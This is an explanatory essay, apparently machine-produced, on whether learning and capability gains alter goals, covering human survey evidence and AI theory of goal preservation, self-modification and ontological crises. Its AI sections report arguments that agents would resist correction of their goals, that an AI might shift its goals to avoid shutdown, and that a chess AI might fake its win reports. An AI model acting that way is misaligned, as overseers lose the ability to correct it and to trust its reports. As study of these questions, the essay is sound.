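# Do learning and cognitive enhancement leave human goals unchanged?

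## The assumption and what would count as a changed goal

Cognitive enhancement means raising a mental ability through training, drugs, brain stimulation or other technology. Education has a similar aim but works over years. People who study for a degree or take a stimulant before an exam often expect to become more capable and still want the same things. Psychologists and economists have gathered evidence about this expectation, and philosophers have argued about it. It also matters for artificial intelligence, because a long-standing argument about self-improving machines includes the same assumption that the machine gets better at reaching its goals while the goals stay the same.

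A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something the agent wants because it helps to achieve something else. A goal can be both. *Choosing Ends* (Schmidtz 2008), a philosophical essay on where goals come from, gives the example of a two-mile run, which a person may want both for the sake of being out running and for health. A person's values are her final goals together with the weight she gives to each.

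Capability is how well an agent predicts, plans and acts, whatever its goals. This definition deliberately excludes wisdom, because in ordinary speech being wiser partly means wanting better things. If capability included wisdom in that sense, becoming more capable would change goals by definition, and there would be nothing to investigate. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) similarly uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. It borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who never cares about pain on a future Tuesday and would choose agony then over the mildest pain on any other day. Some philosophers would call him irrational, but he may still be an excellent planner.

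### Three strengths of the assumption

The assumption may mean that capability can grow without a change of values, that it usually does, or that it always does.

One agent that became more capable and kept its values would prove the "can" claim. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is even weaker, holding that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. Bostrom specifies in a footnote that he means logical possibility. The thesis leaves open how hard such a mind would be to build and how an agent gets from one combination of intelligence and goal to another. Bostrom allows that a mind with an urgent wish to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long, and that enhancement could easily corrupt the values of a digital copy of a human mind.

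Only the "usually" and "always" claims predict how a given agent will turn out. Knowing that a person can live in one town all her life does not help us guess whether a particular neighbour will. "Usually" describes a rate for a particular population and treatment, so how often undergraduates keep their values over four years is a poor guide to how often people keep them on a drug. A single counterexample refutes "always", provided that a value really changed. Defenders of "always" can say of almost any case that the person's deeper goal stayed the same and only the means of pursuing it changed, and sometimes they will be right.

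### One student, four explanations

Schmidtz's essay describes a teenager, Kate, who has no idea what to do with her life, wants a career, and settles on surgery. We can imagine that she starts a biology degree at eighteen to become a surgeon, but graduates in statistics at twenty-two and goes to work for a county health department. Her friends say that university changed her goals.

She may only have found a new means to the same end. If she wanted to save lives, and a course in epidemiology convinced her she would save more of them by working with vaccination records than by performing surgery, her final goal has not changed. Bostrom treats this kind of revision as routine, since any intelligent agent will change its instrumental goals as it learns. Discovering that she was bad at chemistry would have the same effect. In *A Major in Science?*, Stinebrickner and Stinebrickner (2013) followed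 655 students at Berea College in Kentucky, surveying them about twelve times a year from just before their first term. On entry, 20 percent thought a science degree their likeliest outcome, but only 7 percent completed one. The two economists attribute the overoptimism largely to students' mistaken beliefs about how well they would do in science, so most of the fall from 20 to 7 percent was not a loss of interest in the subject. Berea concentrates on students from low-income families, who may arrive knowing less about college than others do, so the numbers may not apply elsewhere.

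Kate may instead have been wrong about what she wanted. A summer in an operating theatre may have taught her that surgery had never appealed to her and that the part of medicine she had liked was diagnosis. In that case her goals at twenty-two are the same as they were at eighteen, and she has corrected a belief about them. Bostrom distinguishes changes in people's goals from changes in their beliefs about those goals, and suggests that people often let their goals drift because they do not know precisely what those goals are.

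A change in the weights someone gives her existing final goals is harder to spot, because she neither gains nor loses a goal. At eighteen, Kate cared about saving lives and about having time for her family, and she still cares about both. But family time now matters more to her, and surgeons have few free evenings. She has the same final goals, but her values have changed, because values include the weights.

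Finally, Kate may have gained or lost a final goal. She may have taken statistics because the timetable required it and come to love it for its own sake, or she may have stopped wanting to heal people. Schmidtz explains how someone can gain a final goal without being irrational. The young Kate has what Schmidtz calls a maieutic end (from the Greek for midwifery), which is the end of acquiring settled ends. She may choose a career because she wants to have one, and pursue it ten years later for other reasons. A student torn between subjects may pick philosophy because she expects to come to see it as good in itself.

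Several of these explanations can hold at once, and in a real Kate they probably would.

### What would tell them apart

Schmidtz's test for an instrumental goal is whether the reason for it disappears when the person stops caring about what it serves. If Kate wants to be a surgeon only for the prestige and then stops caring about prestige, she loses her reason to become one. A final goal remains after the other goals it served are gone. For example, a scholar who nurtured a love of writing to get a university post may well still want to write after retiring.

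Researchers can also correct a person's facts and see whether the goal changes. Wiswall and Zafar (2011), in *Determinants of College Major Choice*, did this with undergraduates at New York University. They started from the observation that different combinations of expectations and preferences can lead to the same choice, since a student may pick economics because they love it or because they believe it pays well. They asked students what they expected to earn in each field, how good they thought they were at it, and how likely they were to graduate in it. Then they gave the students accurate figures for the population and asked again. The students revised their expectations sensibly, but their choice of field depended mainly on their tastes and only weakly on money. Wiswall and Zafar estimate that a 10 percent rise in expected earnings in a field raises a student's chance of choosing it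 by less than 1 percent of its previous value.

"Taste" in that model is a residual that includes enjoyment of coursework, the expected character of the jobs and the cost of switching late in a degree. That switching cost is one reason taste mattered more for third-year students than for beginners. The experiment isolates beliefs about earnings well, but it can't show how much of the remainder is a final goal.

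The other explanations need different evidence. If Kate says she wanted to do statistics all along, her behaviour at eighteen should show some sign of it. If she spent her weekends then practising sutures, she probably invented the "all along" later. To detect a change of weights, someone has to ask her at two different times, given the same facts, how much salary she would give up for free evenings. If statistics has become a new final goal, she will make sacrifices for it even when it brings her nothing else.

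Surveys of values seldom collect any of this. A typical survey asks people to rate how important values such as success and security are to them, then asks again some years later. A high rating for success does not show whether the person wants success for its own sake or for what it brings.

The standard respondents use to rate themselves may also change between the two dates. Researchers call this response shift, a term that Howard and colleagues coined in 1979, according to the review *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes*. They had studied a course meant to make people less dogmatic. Participants rated themselves as more dogmatic after the course than before it, yet in interviews they called it beneficial. Howard's team proposed that the participants' internal standard for dogmatism had changed. To correct for this, they added a "then-test", in which people rate their earlier selves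 after the course, so that both ratings use the same standard. However, the result then depends on memory.

This problem is worse in studies of learning, because learning can itself change the standard people use when they answer. *Testing for response shift in treatment evaluation of change in self‐reported psychopathology*, a paper on psychiatric outpatients, gives improved cognitive abilities and teaching about the illness as reasons why patients may answer the same question differently after treatment. It divides such changes, called response shift, into recalibration of the scale, reconceptualization (the word now means something else to the respondent) and reprioritization (the respondent weighs things differently). All three interfere with a clinician's measurement of symptoms, but reprioritization may be the change that a study of values is looking for, and a correction that removes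 every response shift would remove it too.

Comparing graduates with non-graduates brings in selection effects, which are differences between the groups that existed before university and affected who went. If graduates care more about strangers, the reason may be that people who already cared about strangers were more likely to go to university.

Researchers usually express the size of a change in standard deviations, which measure how far scores typically lie from the mean. If that distance is ten points, a shift of two points is 0.2 standard deviations. But averages can also hide changes in individuals. If half of Kate's class came to care more about money and half came to care less, by the same amount, the average change would be zero even though every student's values had changed.

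### The implant

In *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2014) applies the question to self-improving AI, a system that redesigns its own software or hardware and uses the ability it gains to do so again. He traces this idea to I. J. Good in 1965. Tegmark sets out the argument that such a system would have reason both to become more capable and to keep its present goals, whatever they were. Keeping them is called goal preservation, and Bostrom calls the motive for it "goal-content integrity". To show that the argument sounds plausible, Tegmark asks whether you would accept a brain implant that raised your IQ if you knew it would also make you want to kill your loved ones. He then asks what the evidence is, and says that people often change their goals as they grow wiser.

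The expected answer to the question about the implant is no, and other evidence fits it. Riis, Simmons and Goodwin (2008) found in *Preferences for psychological enhancements* that young, healthy people were much more reluctant to take a drug to enhance a trait they saw as fundamental to who they were, such as social comfort, than a less fundamental one, such as concentration. But this difference disappeared when an advertising line presented the drugs as enabling the fundamental self instead of enhancing it.

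The example is loaded because the change is abhorrent. People do accept gentler changes that they foresee. Bostrom mentions someone who decides to have a child, expecting to value the child for its own sake, despite not particularly liking children at the time.

The larger gap is the condition "if you knew". To refuse a change of goals, an agent must want to keep its present goals and must foresee the change. The implant example addresses the first requirement but assumes the second is met. If a student takes a concentration pill because she believes it will leave her values alone, her willingness to take it isn't evidence of whether it will.

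People may be bad at foreseeing such changes. In *The End of History Illusion*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) asked 2,717 adults to rate the importance of ten basic values. Some then answered as they would have ten years earlier, and others as they thought they would ten years later. People predicted less change over the coming decade than people ten years older recalled from the same decade of life. The gap shrank with age but persisted among people over 50.

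Jarrett (2013), in *The "end of history illusion" illusion*, objected that the study relies on people's memories of themselves and has no data on actual change. The psychologists could partly answer this for personality, because they had compared their results with a separate sample of 3,808 adults who took a personality test twice, about a decade apart. On a measure of agreement where a higher figure means less change, actual change scored 0.52, recalled change 0.51 and predicted change 0.65, so people remembered change about accurately but predicted too little of it. This check did not cover values. The pattern is also not universal. In *Cultural Asymmetry Between Perceptions of Past and Future Personal Change*, British participants expected their basic values to change less than they remembered them changing, while Chinese participants expected about as much change as they remembered.

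Newer work includes the measurements of change that Jarrett asked for, though again for personality. In *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026) asked 887 American adults how much various characteristics change over a lifetime. They expected personality traits to change less than nearly everything else on the list. But in long-running surveys of 166,971 people in four countries, the traits changed about as much as life satisfaction, health or income, and often more. The respondents were judging people in general, however, and a person might be a better judge of her own future.

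What counts as a changed goal in a machine depends on the machine. Theorists often describe an agent by its utility function, a formula that gives each possible outcome a number for how much the agent wants it. This formula contains both the agent's final goals and their weights, so a change of values is a change in the formula. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, are not built with such a formula. Developers adjust a model's billions of internal numbers until it predicts text well, then adjust them further using answers written by people and people's preferences between the model's own answers. Researchers have to infer any resulting goals from the model's behaviour, much as Kate's friends have to infer hers.

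They can also look at what a model writes about its values, but this has the same problem as surveys. Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, ran 54 experiments in which six language models rewrote their own system prompts, the standing instructions given to a model before a conversation. Honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared as stated values in all six models and persisted, even in a run of 101 rewrites. But the models were editing their instructions and not their internal numbers, and Stroganov measured the wording of the prompts, which is only indirect evidence of how a model acts.

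## Why a goal-directed agent would try to keep its goals

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom had each set out the reasoning behind Tegmark's implant question some years before he posed it. Omohundro (2008) argued in *The basic AI drives* that self-improvement would lead almost all AI systems to protect their utility functions from modification. Bostrom listed goal preservation among the instrumental goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue, along with surviving, getting smarter and acquiring resources.

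A goal-directed agent takes whichever action it expects to serve its goal best. A capable enough agent will find that it can also change itself, for example by rewriting its own software. A rewrite that makes it learn faster is attractive because it helps with every later step. But a rewrite that slightly alters its goal lasts just as long, and the agent pursues the altered goal from then on.

An agent deciding whether to change its goal still has the old one, so it judges the new goal by the old one. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes a machine that makes paperclips and considers switching to thumbtacks. Its only standard for comparing the two goals is how many paperclips each would lead to, so it will usually stick with paperclips.

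*AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a ten-minute presentation of the 2008 paper, describes an agent that loves books but acquires the goal of burning them, through some mutation or at the suggestion of a malicious arsonist. The agent then works against everything it used to care about. A more capable agent would find more books to burn, so an agent that expects to become much more capable has even more reason to secure its goal first.

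Bostrom's version applies to goals about the future. An agent is more likely to achieve such a goal if it still has the goal later, so it has a reason now to prevent the goal from changing. Bostrom thinks that for software this reason is in a sense more basic than the reason to survive, because a program can copy itself or move to another machine, and any copy that has the goal can continue to pursue it.

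Omohundro called such tendencies "drives", meaning they will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom finds the word misleading because it suggests an urge. People have no drive to file tax returns, but they file them because they have worked out that not filing would get them into trouble. An agent likewise has to reason its way to preserving its goals, and it may not do so if it reasons badly or has never considered the matter.

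The agent also has to know what its goal is. Omohundro expects that early AI systems may hold their goals implicitly, in some algorithm, and will want to write them out clearly so that later versions can follow them. He relies on a theorem from economics: an agent that does not act as if it were maximising some utility function can lose resources and get nothing in return. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles. To stop, this traveller has to give up one of the three preferences, and the preferences themselves don't determine which. So an agent that makes inconsistent goals consistent may change them, and the argument for keeping goals applies fully only to goals that were consistent to begin with. Bostrom notes that some people might likewise want to modify their final goals to make them less inconsistent.

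### When an agent would change its own goals

Both authors allow exceptions. Omohundro says they arise because an agent has to store its utility function in some physical form, which takes up space and may be readable by others.

If storage space is short, an agent may delete a part of its utility function that it never expects to use. A lifeboat robot, for example, might drop its preferences about deserts. Omohundro thinks this is unlikely to matter much. An agent may also have a goal about its own goals. In Omohundro's deliberately odd example, an agent that wants its stored utility function to have the value zero for as long as possible can best achieve this by overwriting the function. In Bostrom's more familiar example, someone might want to become the type of person who is motivated by compassion, and would count the change as a success.

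An agent may, however, have reason to change its goals when it deals with other agents. Omohundro credits Carl Shulman with the idea that an agent could add a taste for revenge to its utility function, even revenge that leaves it worse off, and reveal this to deter a possible attacker. Bostrom makes a similar point about promises: partners may refuse a good deal if they can't trust the agent to keep its side, so it might adopt promise-keeping as a final goal and let them verify the change. Others may also have preferences about what the agent wants, which gives it a reason to change its goals to please or frustrate them.

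Miller and colleagues describe an AI system that promises a person, Alice, a reward if she treats it well. Alice can foresee that the system will gain nothing by rewarding her afterward, so she treats it badly. If the system could visibly rewrite its utility function to make itself strongly averse to breaking promises, Alice would cooperate and the system would do better by the standard of its *old* utility function. This works only if the system cares how others treat it and they can at least partly observe its goals.

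Miller and colleagues also describe a paperclip-making AI whose programmers are likely to switch it off. It changes its goals to give their wishes the same weight as paperclips, because it will make more paperclips that way than if it is switched off. When it later becomes powerful enough to turn everyone into paperclips, it no longer wants to. Miller and colleagues expect such changes to depend on the competition an AI faces. An AI far stronger than everyone else has no need to bargain, but one among thousands of equals might give up almost all of its original goal to survive.

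In these cases, the change of goal depends partly on capability, because a smarter agent may see bargains that a less intelligent one would miss. This matters for the assumption that agents become more capable and still want the same things. But the mechanism requires that others can read an agent's goals, and Omohundro warned in 2008, in a passage that Miller and colleagues quote, that revealing goals believably introduces further complications.

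A change of pursuits may leave the final goal unchanged, as with Kate's move to statistics. Miller and colleagues mention an agent that wants one thing if a mathematical conjecture is true and another if it is false. Proving the conjecture may completely change the agent's behaviour, but it doesn't change the agent's utility function, which already covered both possibilities.

### Three ways of scoring the future

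Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalized Omohundro's argument in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* and looked for situations where it fails. At every step in their model, the agent acts on the world and chooses the utility function or decision rule that its next version will use. Each step brings it a utility between 0 and 1. The agent adds these up, counting each step γ (gamma) times as much as the one before, where γ is a number below 1. If γ is 0.9, the highest possible total is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, which comes to 10.

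Their example is an AI that plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface. Its utility depends on winning. A bug in the interface lets the AI type a command that replaces its utility function with one that gives the maximum score whatever happens. Whether it does so depends on how it scores the future.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose each game is one step, γ is 0.9, and the AI earns an average of 0.6 a game while it is trying to win and 0.1 once it has stopped caring. The table gives the total that each of three kinds of agent would expect from the next game onwards.

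| Kind of agent | Utility function it uses to score later games | Version it expects to choose the later moves | Total if it keeps its goal | Total if it types the command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have by then | Makes no difference | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | The one it has now | The present one | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | The one it has now | The altered one | 6 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent types the command because, as Everitt and colleagues prove, no other plan scores higher by its own measure. They warn that it might then care only about staying switched on to enjoy its perfect score. The ignorant agent assumes that changing itself won't affect how it plays, so it is indifferent to such changes and may wreck its goal by accident. The student with the concentration pill is in much the same position. Only the realistic agent predicts that the command would make it play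 carelessly, and it scores the resulting defeats as losses.

Everitt and colleagues conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the effects of modifying itself and judges the future by its current utility function. In their proof, they suppose that the agent's current version chooses perfectly by the original utility function. It will not hand over to a successor that would choose worse in some situation that might arise, because handing over to the original decision rule would give a higher expected total utility. The next version therefore also chooses perfectly by the original utility function, and the same reasoning applies to each version after it. The agent can still rewrite itself to run faster, provided the new version acts equally well.

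They admit that it is "nearly tautological" for a realistic agent to do well by its original utility function, since they define it to maximise that function. The theorem adds that every best plan for such an agent is safe in this sense, whereas Bill Hibbard had earlier shown only that a safe best plan exists. It also relies on the strong assumptions that the agent maximises perfectly and knows exactly what each modification would do.

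The theorem also doesn't rule out the chess AI tampering with the chess program so that it reports wins. The AI's utility function would stay the same, but it would receive false information. Miller and colleagues think that when an AI games its measure of success this way, its designers were probably wrong about its goal, which had been to get a high reading on that measure from the start.

Goal preservation also has drawbacks. If an agent's designers specify the wrong utility function and try to correct it, a realistic agent will resist. If they give it a provisional utility function and intend it to learn a better one, it may rewrite itself to stop learning.

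### The timing problem

The realistic agent keeps its goal because it evaluates the future with its current utility function. In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) deny that rationality requires an agent to keep its goals. They distinguish means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. Omohundro and Bostrom can rely only on means-rationality, because they want their conclusion to hold for agents with any final goal, however pointless. Southan, Ward and Semler argue that abandoning a goal doesn't violate means-rationality, because the agent never fails to take the means to a goal it has at the time.

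Suppose Ronya's goal is to eat cake whenever someone offers it to her. She drops this goal on Monday night and turns down a slice on Tuesday. She hasn't failed on Tuesday, because eating cake is no longer her goal. On Monday she had the goal but nobody offered her cake, so she doesn't seem to be irrational at any moment.

A critic in the online discussion of Southan and colleagues' *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that an agent who lets a goal lapse acts irrationally while she still has it. In the critic's example, Marian wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she knows she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button to preserve it. If she doesn't press it, she ignores a necessary means to something she wants at the time. Southan and colleagues anticipated this "delay objection". They agree that it is normally irrational to ensure that one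 will later lack the means to a goal, but they make an exception when what one will lack is the goal itself. They argue that abandoning a goal can lead to failure only after the goal is gone, and by then the failure is not the agent's. The critic replies that neglecting the means is irrational whether or not the agent still has the goal when the failure comes.

The disagreement depends on what Marian wants. If she wants the wall to be blue, then on the first day she is trying to avoid an unpainted wall on the second, whatever she will think of it by then. If she only wants to avoid failing at whatever goals she has at the time, dropping the goal is as good as painting the wall. The first description fits most of what we ordinarily call goals, and the critic is right about agents with goals of that kind, including Omohundro's, which care about chess games or books.

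Some participants in the discussion express the same contrast in formulas. An agent can add up how good each future moment is by its present values, or by the values it will have at that moment. One participant points out that an agent using its future values would want to adopt very easy goals at once, as the hedonistic chess player does. Southan replies that the paper doesn't predict what an agent will do and has nothing to do with maximising satisfaction. On this view, abandoning a goal doesn't leave the agent dissatisfied, though it need not satisfy the agent.

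Southan also concedes that keeping a goal usually helps to achieve it and is usually rational, and that there may be other reasons to expect an AI to keep its goals, such as developers building it to judge the future by its present values. So the argument still applies to agents that judge the future this way, but the objection shows that we can't tell from an agent's intelligence alone whether it is one of them. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, who applies decision theory to a superintelligent agent whose desires are unknown, finds a bias towards keeping those desires, in line with Bostrom, though a bias is weaker than a requirement.

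### Wanting to keep a goal and keeping it

An agent's reason to do something can also be too weak to determine what it does. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that none of the leading arguments for instrumental convergence establishes a version strong enough to support the fear that AI systems will seek power and disempower humanity. Simple arithmetic shows why a similar question arises for goal preservation.

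Suppose an agent produces 100 units a year of whatever it values. An upgrade would raise its output to 300, but with probability q it would also replace the agent's goal, and the agent would then produce nothing that it values now. The expected output of what it values now is 300 × (1 − q) after the upgrade, which is more than 100 whenever q is below two thirds. The agent will therefore accept some upgrades that are more likely to replace its goal than to preserve it.

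Even a 5 percent risk of losing the goal accumulates over repeated upgrades. If the agent accepts ten upgrades in a row, each of which triples its output, the chance that the goal survives all ten is 0.95^10, or about 60 percent. After fourteen upgrades it is below half. The agent is still calculating correctly, because each upgrade multiplies its expected output by 2.85, and the much larger output in the cases where the goal survives makes up for the cases where it doesn't. If the risk were exactly two thirds per upgrade, ten upgrades would leave the expected output unchanged at 100, but the goal would have only a 1 in 59,049 chance of surviving.

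Some agents would be more careful. If pursuing the new goal would do active harm, as with the book-burner, and each unit the upgraded agent produces counts as a loss of one unit, the acceptable risk falls from two thirds to one third. An agent that values each extra unit of output less than the last will also accept less risk. If it values the square root of its output, for example, it will refuse any risk above about 42 percent. An agent that can wait may test the upgrade first. If each upgrade carries a 1 percent risk, its goal has a 90 percent chance of surviving ten upgrades.

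Upgrades may also change a goal slightly instead of replacing it. If the upgraded agent would produce 300 units but put a tenth of its effort into something new, 270 units would still serve its present goal, so it would accept the upgrade. It would refuse only if less than a third of the new output served that goal. This follows from Miller and colleagues' rule that a rational agent should change its utility function if and only if it expects to do better by its current one. However, small changes can add up, because each new version judges the next upgrade by its own slightly different goal. After ten upgrades that each divert a tenth of the effort still serving the original goal, only about 35 percent of the effort will serve it.

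The agent in these examples makes no errors in its calculations. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, made the agent in Everitt and colleagues' model slightly imperfect. Their agent starts with a plan whose expected total is at most ε below the best possible. They found that if the agent can modify itself, the value it loses from step t onwards can grow to ε/γᵗ⁻¹, until it loses all the value available.

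If the discount factor γ is 0.9, the best possible total is 10, and a margin of error ε of 0.1 is 1 percent of that. Because the agent discounts the future, losing everything from step 45 onwards reduces the total, as calculated at step 1, by less than 0.1. The agent can therefore install a successor that will abandon the goal at step 45 and still stay within its margin of error. By step 23, the possible loss from then on is already a tenth of the best possible total. Making the agent ten times more accurate delays the complete loss by only 22 steps.

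In Tětek and colleagues' model, errors of knowledge cause a loss that doesn't grow over time, unlike the loss from imperfect choices. They show that if the agent's utility function is wrong by up to 0.01 at each step, but it otherwise chooses perfectly, it can lose at most 0.2 of the 10, however long it runs. If its predictions are off by up to one percentage point, it can lose about 1.65, which is more serious but also doesn't grow. Such an agent still chooses perfectly given what it believes, so it won't install a successor that it considers worse. Learning more about the world therefore reduces a loss that, in this model, was already limited.

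These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that every imperfect agent would deteriorate this way. The growing loss also depends on discounting. An agent that truly cares less about later years has lost very little by its own standard, so the result is worrying mainly if its designers added discounting for convenience and wanted the agent to serve the goal indefinitely. Knowing about its own imperfection might not make an agent safer, since it would reason about that imperfection with the same imperfect methods.

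Both this model and the one it extends define the utility function over a fixed set of possible actions and observations. An agent that learns may also revise its ontology, the concepts it uses to describe the world. Bostrom notes that it might then have to translate its goal into the new concepts.

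## What happens to a goal when its concepts are replaced

An agent can protect its goal perfectly and still learn something that leaves it not knowing what to aim at. We state goals using concepts such as "soul", "pain" and "me", which depend on a picture of the world. If that picture is wrong, a concept may apply to nothing, cover two different things or have no clear boundary. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) called this an ontological crisis. The agent has a better model of the world, but its goal may have no clear meaning in that model.

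### Empty, split and blurred concepts

Tegmark imagines programmers telling a friendly AI to maximise the number of people whose souls go to heaven. The AI first tries to increase compassion and church attendance. Then it reaches a complete scientific understanding of human consciousness and discovers that souls don't exist. Tegmark thinks the same could happen to any goal we state in today's concepts, such as maximising the meaningfulness of human life.

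The AI's goal is intact in one sense, since it would still send souls to heaven if there were any. But every action now saves zero souls, so the goal gives the AI no reason to prefer one action to another. Its other goals, however weak, will therefore determine what it does.

Losing one's religion looks like the human equivalent, and *Ontological crisis*, a short entry on the forum LessWrong, gives it as a clear example. A believer's motives may stop making sense, and the person then has to rebuild them. Wei Dai disagrees in the essay *Ontological crisis in humans*, arguing that a world of gods, oneself, other people and dumb matter is much like the same world without the gods. Dai is right that most of the believer's concepts survive, but the effect on behaviour depends on how much the person's values relied on the concept of God. A commenter on the essay considers someone who ranks avoiding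 God's displeasure above everything else. Once this person stops believing, preferences that hardly ever affected their choices determine all of them.

A changed view of personal identity can split a concept in two. Suppose a woman wants to be alive in fifty years. In ordinary life, the future person who has her memories also has her body, so she has never had to ask which of the two her survival depends on. Then suppose a machine can scan her brain and build a copy that remembers being her, but the scan destroys her body. She may step into the machine to escape a fatal illness if she decides that survival depends on memory, but she will refuse if she decides it depends on the body. Dai expects such problems to become serious if people can one day have many copies of themselves or merge into group minds.

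Pain is a concept with unclear borders. According to Dai, we picture the world as though each person had a label showing how much pain they are in, but nothing in physics corresponds to such a label. Another participant in the discussion gave the practical example of asking when a fetus or baby becomes able to feel pain that matters morally, and whether animals can. Someone who wants to reduce pain could learn exactly which nerve cells fire in a hooked fish and still not know whether that counts as the pain they want to reduce.

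Most people live with such problems without much trouble. Dai contrasts them with a robot that collects spare change around a house. Its goal refers to everyday objects, and when a prankster upgrades its model of the world to particle physics, the robot can no longer find any coins in the model and its program crashes. Dai thinks people avoid this because they keep their everyday concepts, and the values that go with them, and use physics only for particular calculations. So we can learn little about an agent that does replace its concepts from the fact that physicists still want coins.

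### Translating a goal, step by step

One way to avoid the problem is to define the goal in terms of the agent's sensor readings, because the possible readings stay the same whatever theory the agent holds. De Blanc rejected this because designers usually care about the world outside, and an agent whose only goal is to get certain readings may fake them, as the chess AI could fake its wins. He looked for a systematic way to carry a utility function from an old ontology to a new one.

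This example applies the method to a smaller world than de Blanc's. A robot believes that it is in a corridor with two cells, left and right. It can step left or right, and if it steps into a wall it stays where it is. A sensor reports which end wall is nearer. The robot's utility function gives the right cell a value of 1 and the left cell 0. The robot then learns that the corridor has three cells, and that in the middle cell the sensor gives each of its two reports half the time.

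First, the robot writes both models as tables of probabilities that show where each step leads from each cell and what the sensor reads there. The names of the cells don't matter, because the method compares only how the cells behave.

Next, the robot looks for a map, φ (phi), from the new cells back to the old ones. The map may divide a new cell among several old cells, in shares that add up to 1. The robot also needs a second map, from the old cells to the new ones.

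It then tests how well each model can imitate the other. For example, the new model predicts that a step right from the left cell leads to the middle. To imitate this with the old model, the robot translates the left cell into the old model's left cell, simulates a step to the right in that model and translates the result back. It repeats this for every cell and step, in both directions, and also compares the sensor reports. De Blanc measures the mismatch by Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is large when the imitation gives a low probability to an outcome that is likely under the imitated model. A search program adjusts both maps to make the total mismatch as small as it can.

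Finally, the robot values each new cell at the average of the old values, weighted by the shares in φ.

| New cell | Share mapped to old left | Share mapped to old right | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Right | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The sensor identifies the two ends, and the middle cell resembles both old cells equally. The second map therefore sends each old cell to the matching end with a probability of about two thirds and to the middle with a probability of about one third. This makes the imitation imperfect. In the example above, the true result is the middle cell, but the imitation gives it a probability of only about a third.

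The old goal did not determine the middle cell's value of ½. In the two-cell corridor, being next to the right wall and being away from the left wall were the same thing, so the goal did not have to specify which mattered. In the three-cell corridor, the middle cell would be worth 0 if the goal were to be next to the right wall and 1 if it were to be away from the left wall. The method assigns ½ based on how the cells behave, not on why anyone wanted the robot on the right.

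The choice affects what the robot does. Suppose it can either go to the middle for certain or gamble, with a 60 percent chance of reaching the right end and a 40 percent chance of reaching the left. It gambles if the middle is worth ½, but not if the middle is worth 1.

In de Blanc's example, a robot wants to be at the right end of a corridor that turns out to have five cells instead of four. In the best of ten runs, the program divided the new middle cell almost equally between the two inner cells of the old corridor. Both were worth 0 to the robot, so the division made no difference and the robot still headed for the right end. If it had wanted to be in the third of the four cells, the new middle cell would have been worth about half as much as the cell to its right. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and hopes it will lead others to work on the problem.

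Colthurst (2013) doubts that the translated utility function is the one the robot would really want. Colthurst imagines a robot that thinks a line has ten positions, each worth more than the one before, and then learns that it has a hundred. If each old position corresponds to a block of ten new ones, the robot has no reason to move forward within a block. Colthurst would prefer the value to rise smoothly and argues that designers have to supply "meta-preferences", such as a preference for smooth or simple utility functions. A commenter replied that de Blanc's map can divide a new position between old ones, so the value could rise smoothly. The middle cell shows that this is true, but someone still has to decide whether the value should rise smoothly.

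The method gives an even stranger answer for an AI that wants to save souls. In the AI's old model, churchgoing leads to heaven and staying away leads to hell, while in the new model everyone who dies is just dead. The closest match divides "dead" equally between "in heaven" and "in hell". If the AI applies this to each person, every dead person counts as half a saved soul, so it will want as many people as possible to live and die. This happens because the method always picks the nearest match, even when the old concept refers to nothing.

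### When new possibilities appear

Decision theorists have studied a milder change, in which an agent becomes aware of new possibilities but keeps its old concepts. In the standard Bayesian account of learning, an agent divides its confidence among a list of possibilities and rules some out as evidence arrives, but it cannot add to the list. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2010) extends the account to allow additions. One of its examples is syphilis, which it describes as a consequence of sex that Europeans could not have considered before the discovery of the New World.

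In their theory, when the list grows, the agent ranks gambles among the old outcomes as it did before, and the relative probabilities of the old possibilities stay the same.

Suppose you are deciding whether to go to the cinema without knowing what is on. You think a comedy is twice as likely as a thriller. You value a comedy at 10, a thriller at 20 and an evening at home at 12. Going out is worth ⅔ × 10 + ⅓ × 20, or about 13.3, so you decide to go. Then you realise that the film could be a drama, and you give that a probability of a quarter. Under the rule, a comedy must still be twice as likely as a thriller, so their probabilities become a half and a quarter. If you value a drama at u, going out is now worth 10 + u/4, which is better than staying at home only if u is more than 8.

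The theory doesn't determine the quarter or u. Karni and Vierø acknowledge that it doesn't predict the probability of new events. Their main theorem also leaves open the value of new outcomes. It requires only that the new utility function agree with the old one on the old outcomes, so you can satisfy it whether you love dramas or hate them. The theory derives people's values from their choices, and choices between comedies and thrillers don't show what you think of dramas.

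Economists have long known about this gap. In *Probabilistic Sophistication and Reverse Bayesianism*, Karni and Vierø (2013) quote Lancaster's complaint from 1966 that even complete knowledge of a consumer's preferences among existing goods gives "absolutely no information" about the preferences once a new good arrives. They reply that their theory does give some information, about the person's attitude to risk and relative beliefs. Karni and Vierø (2016) later assign a utility to consequences that the person can't yet imagine. But that utility reflects how the person feels about surprises in general, and someone who dreads surprises may still be delighted by a particular one.

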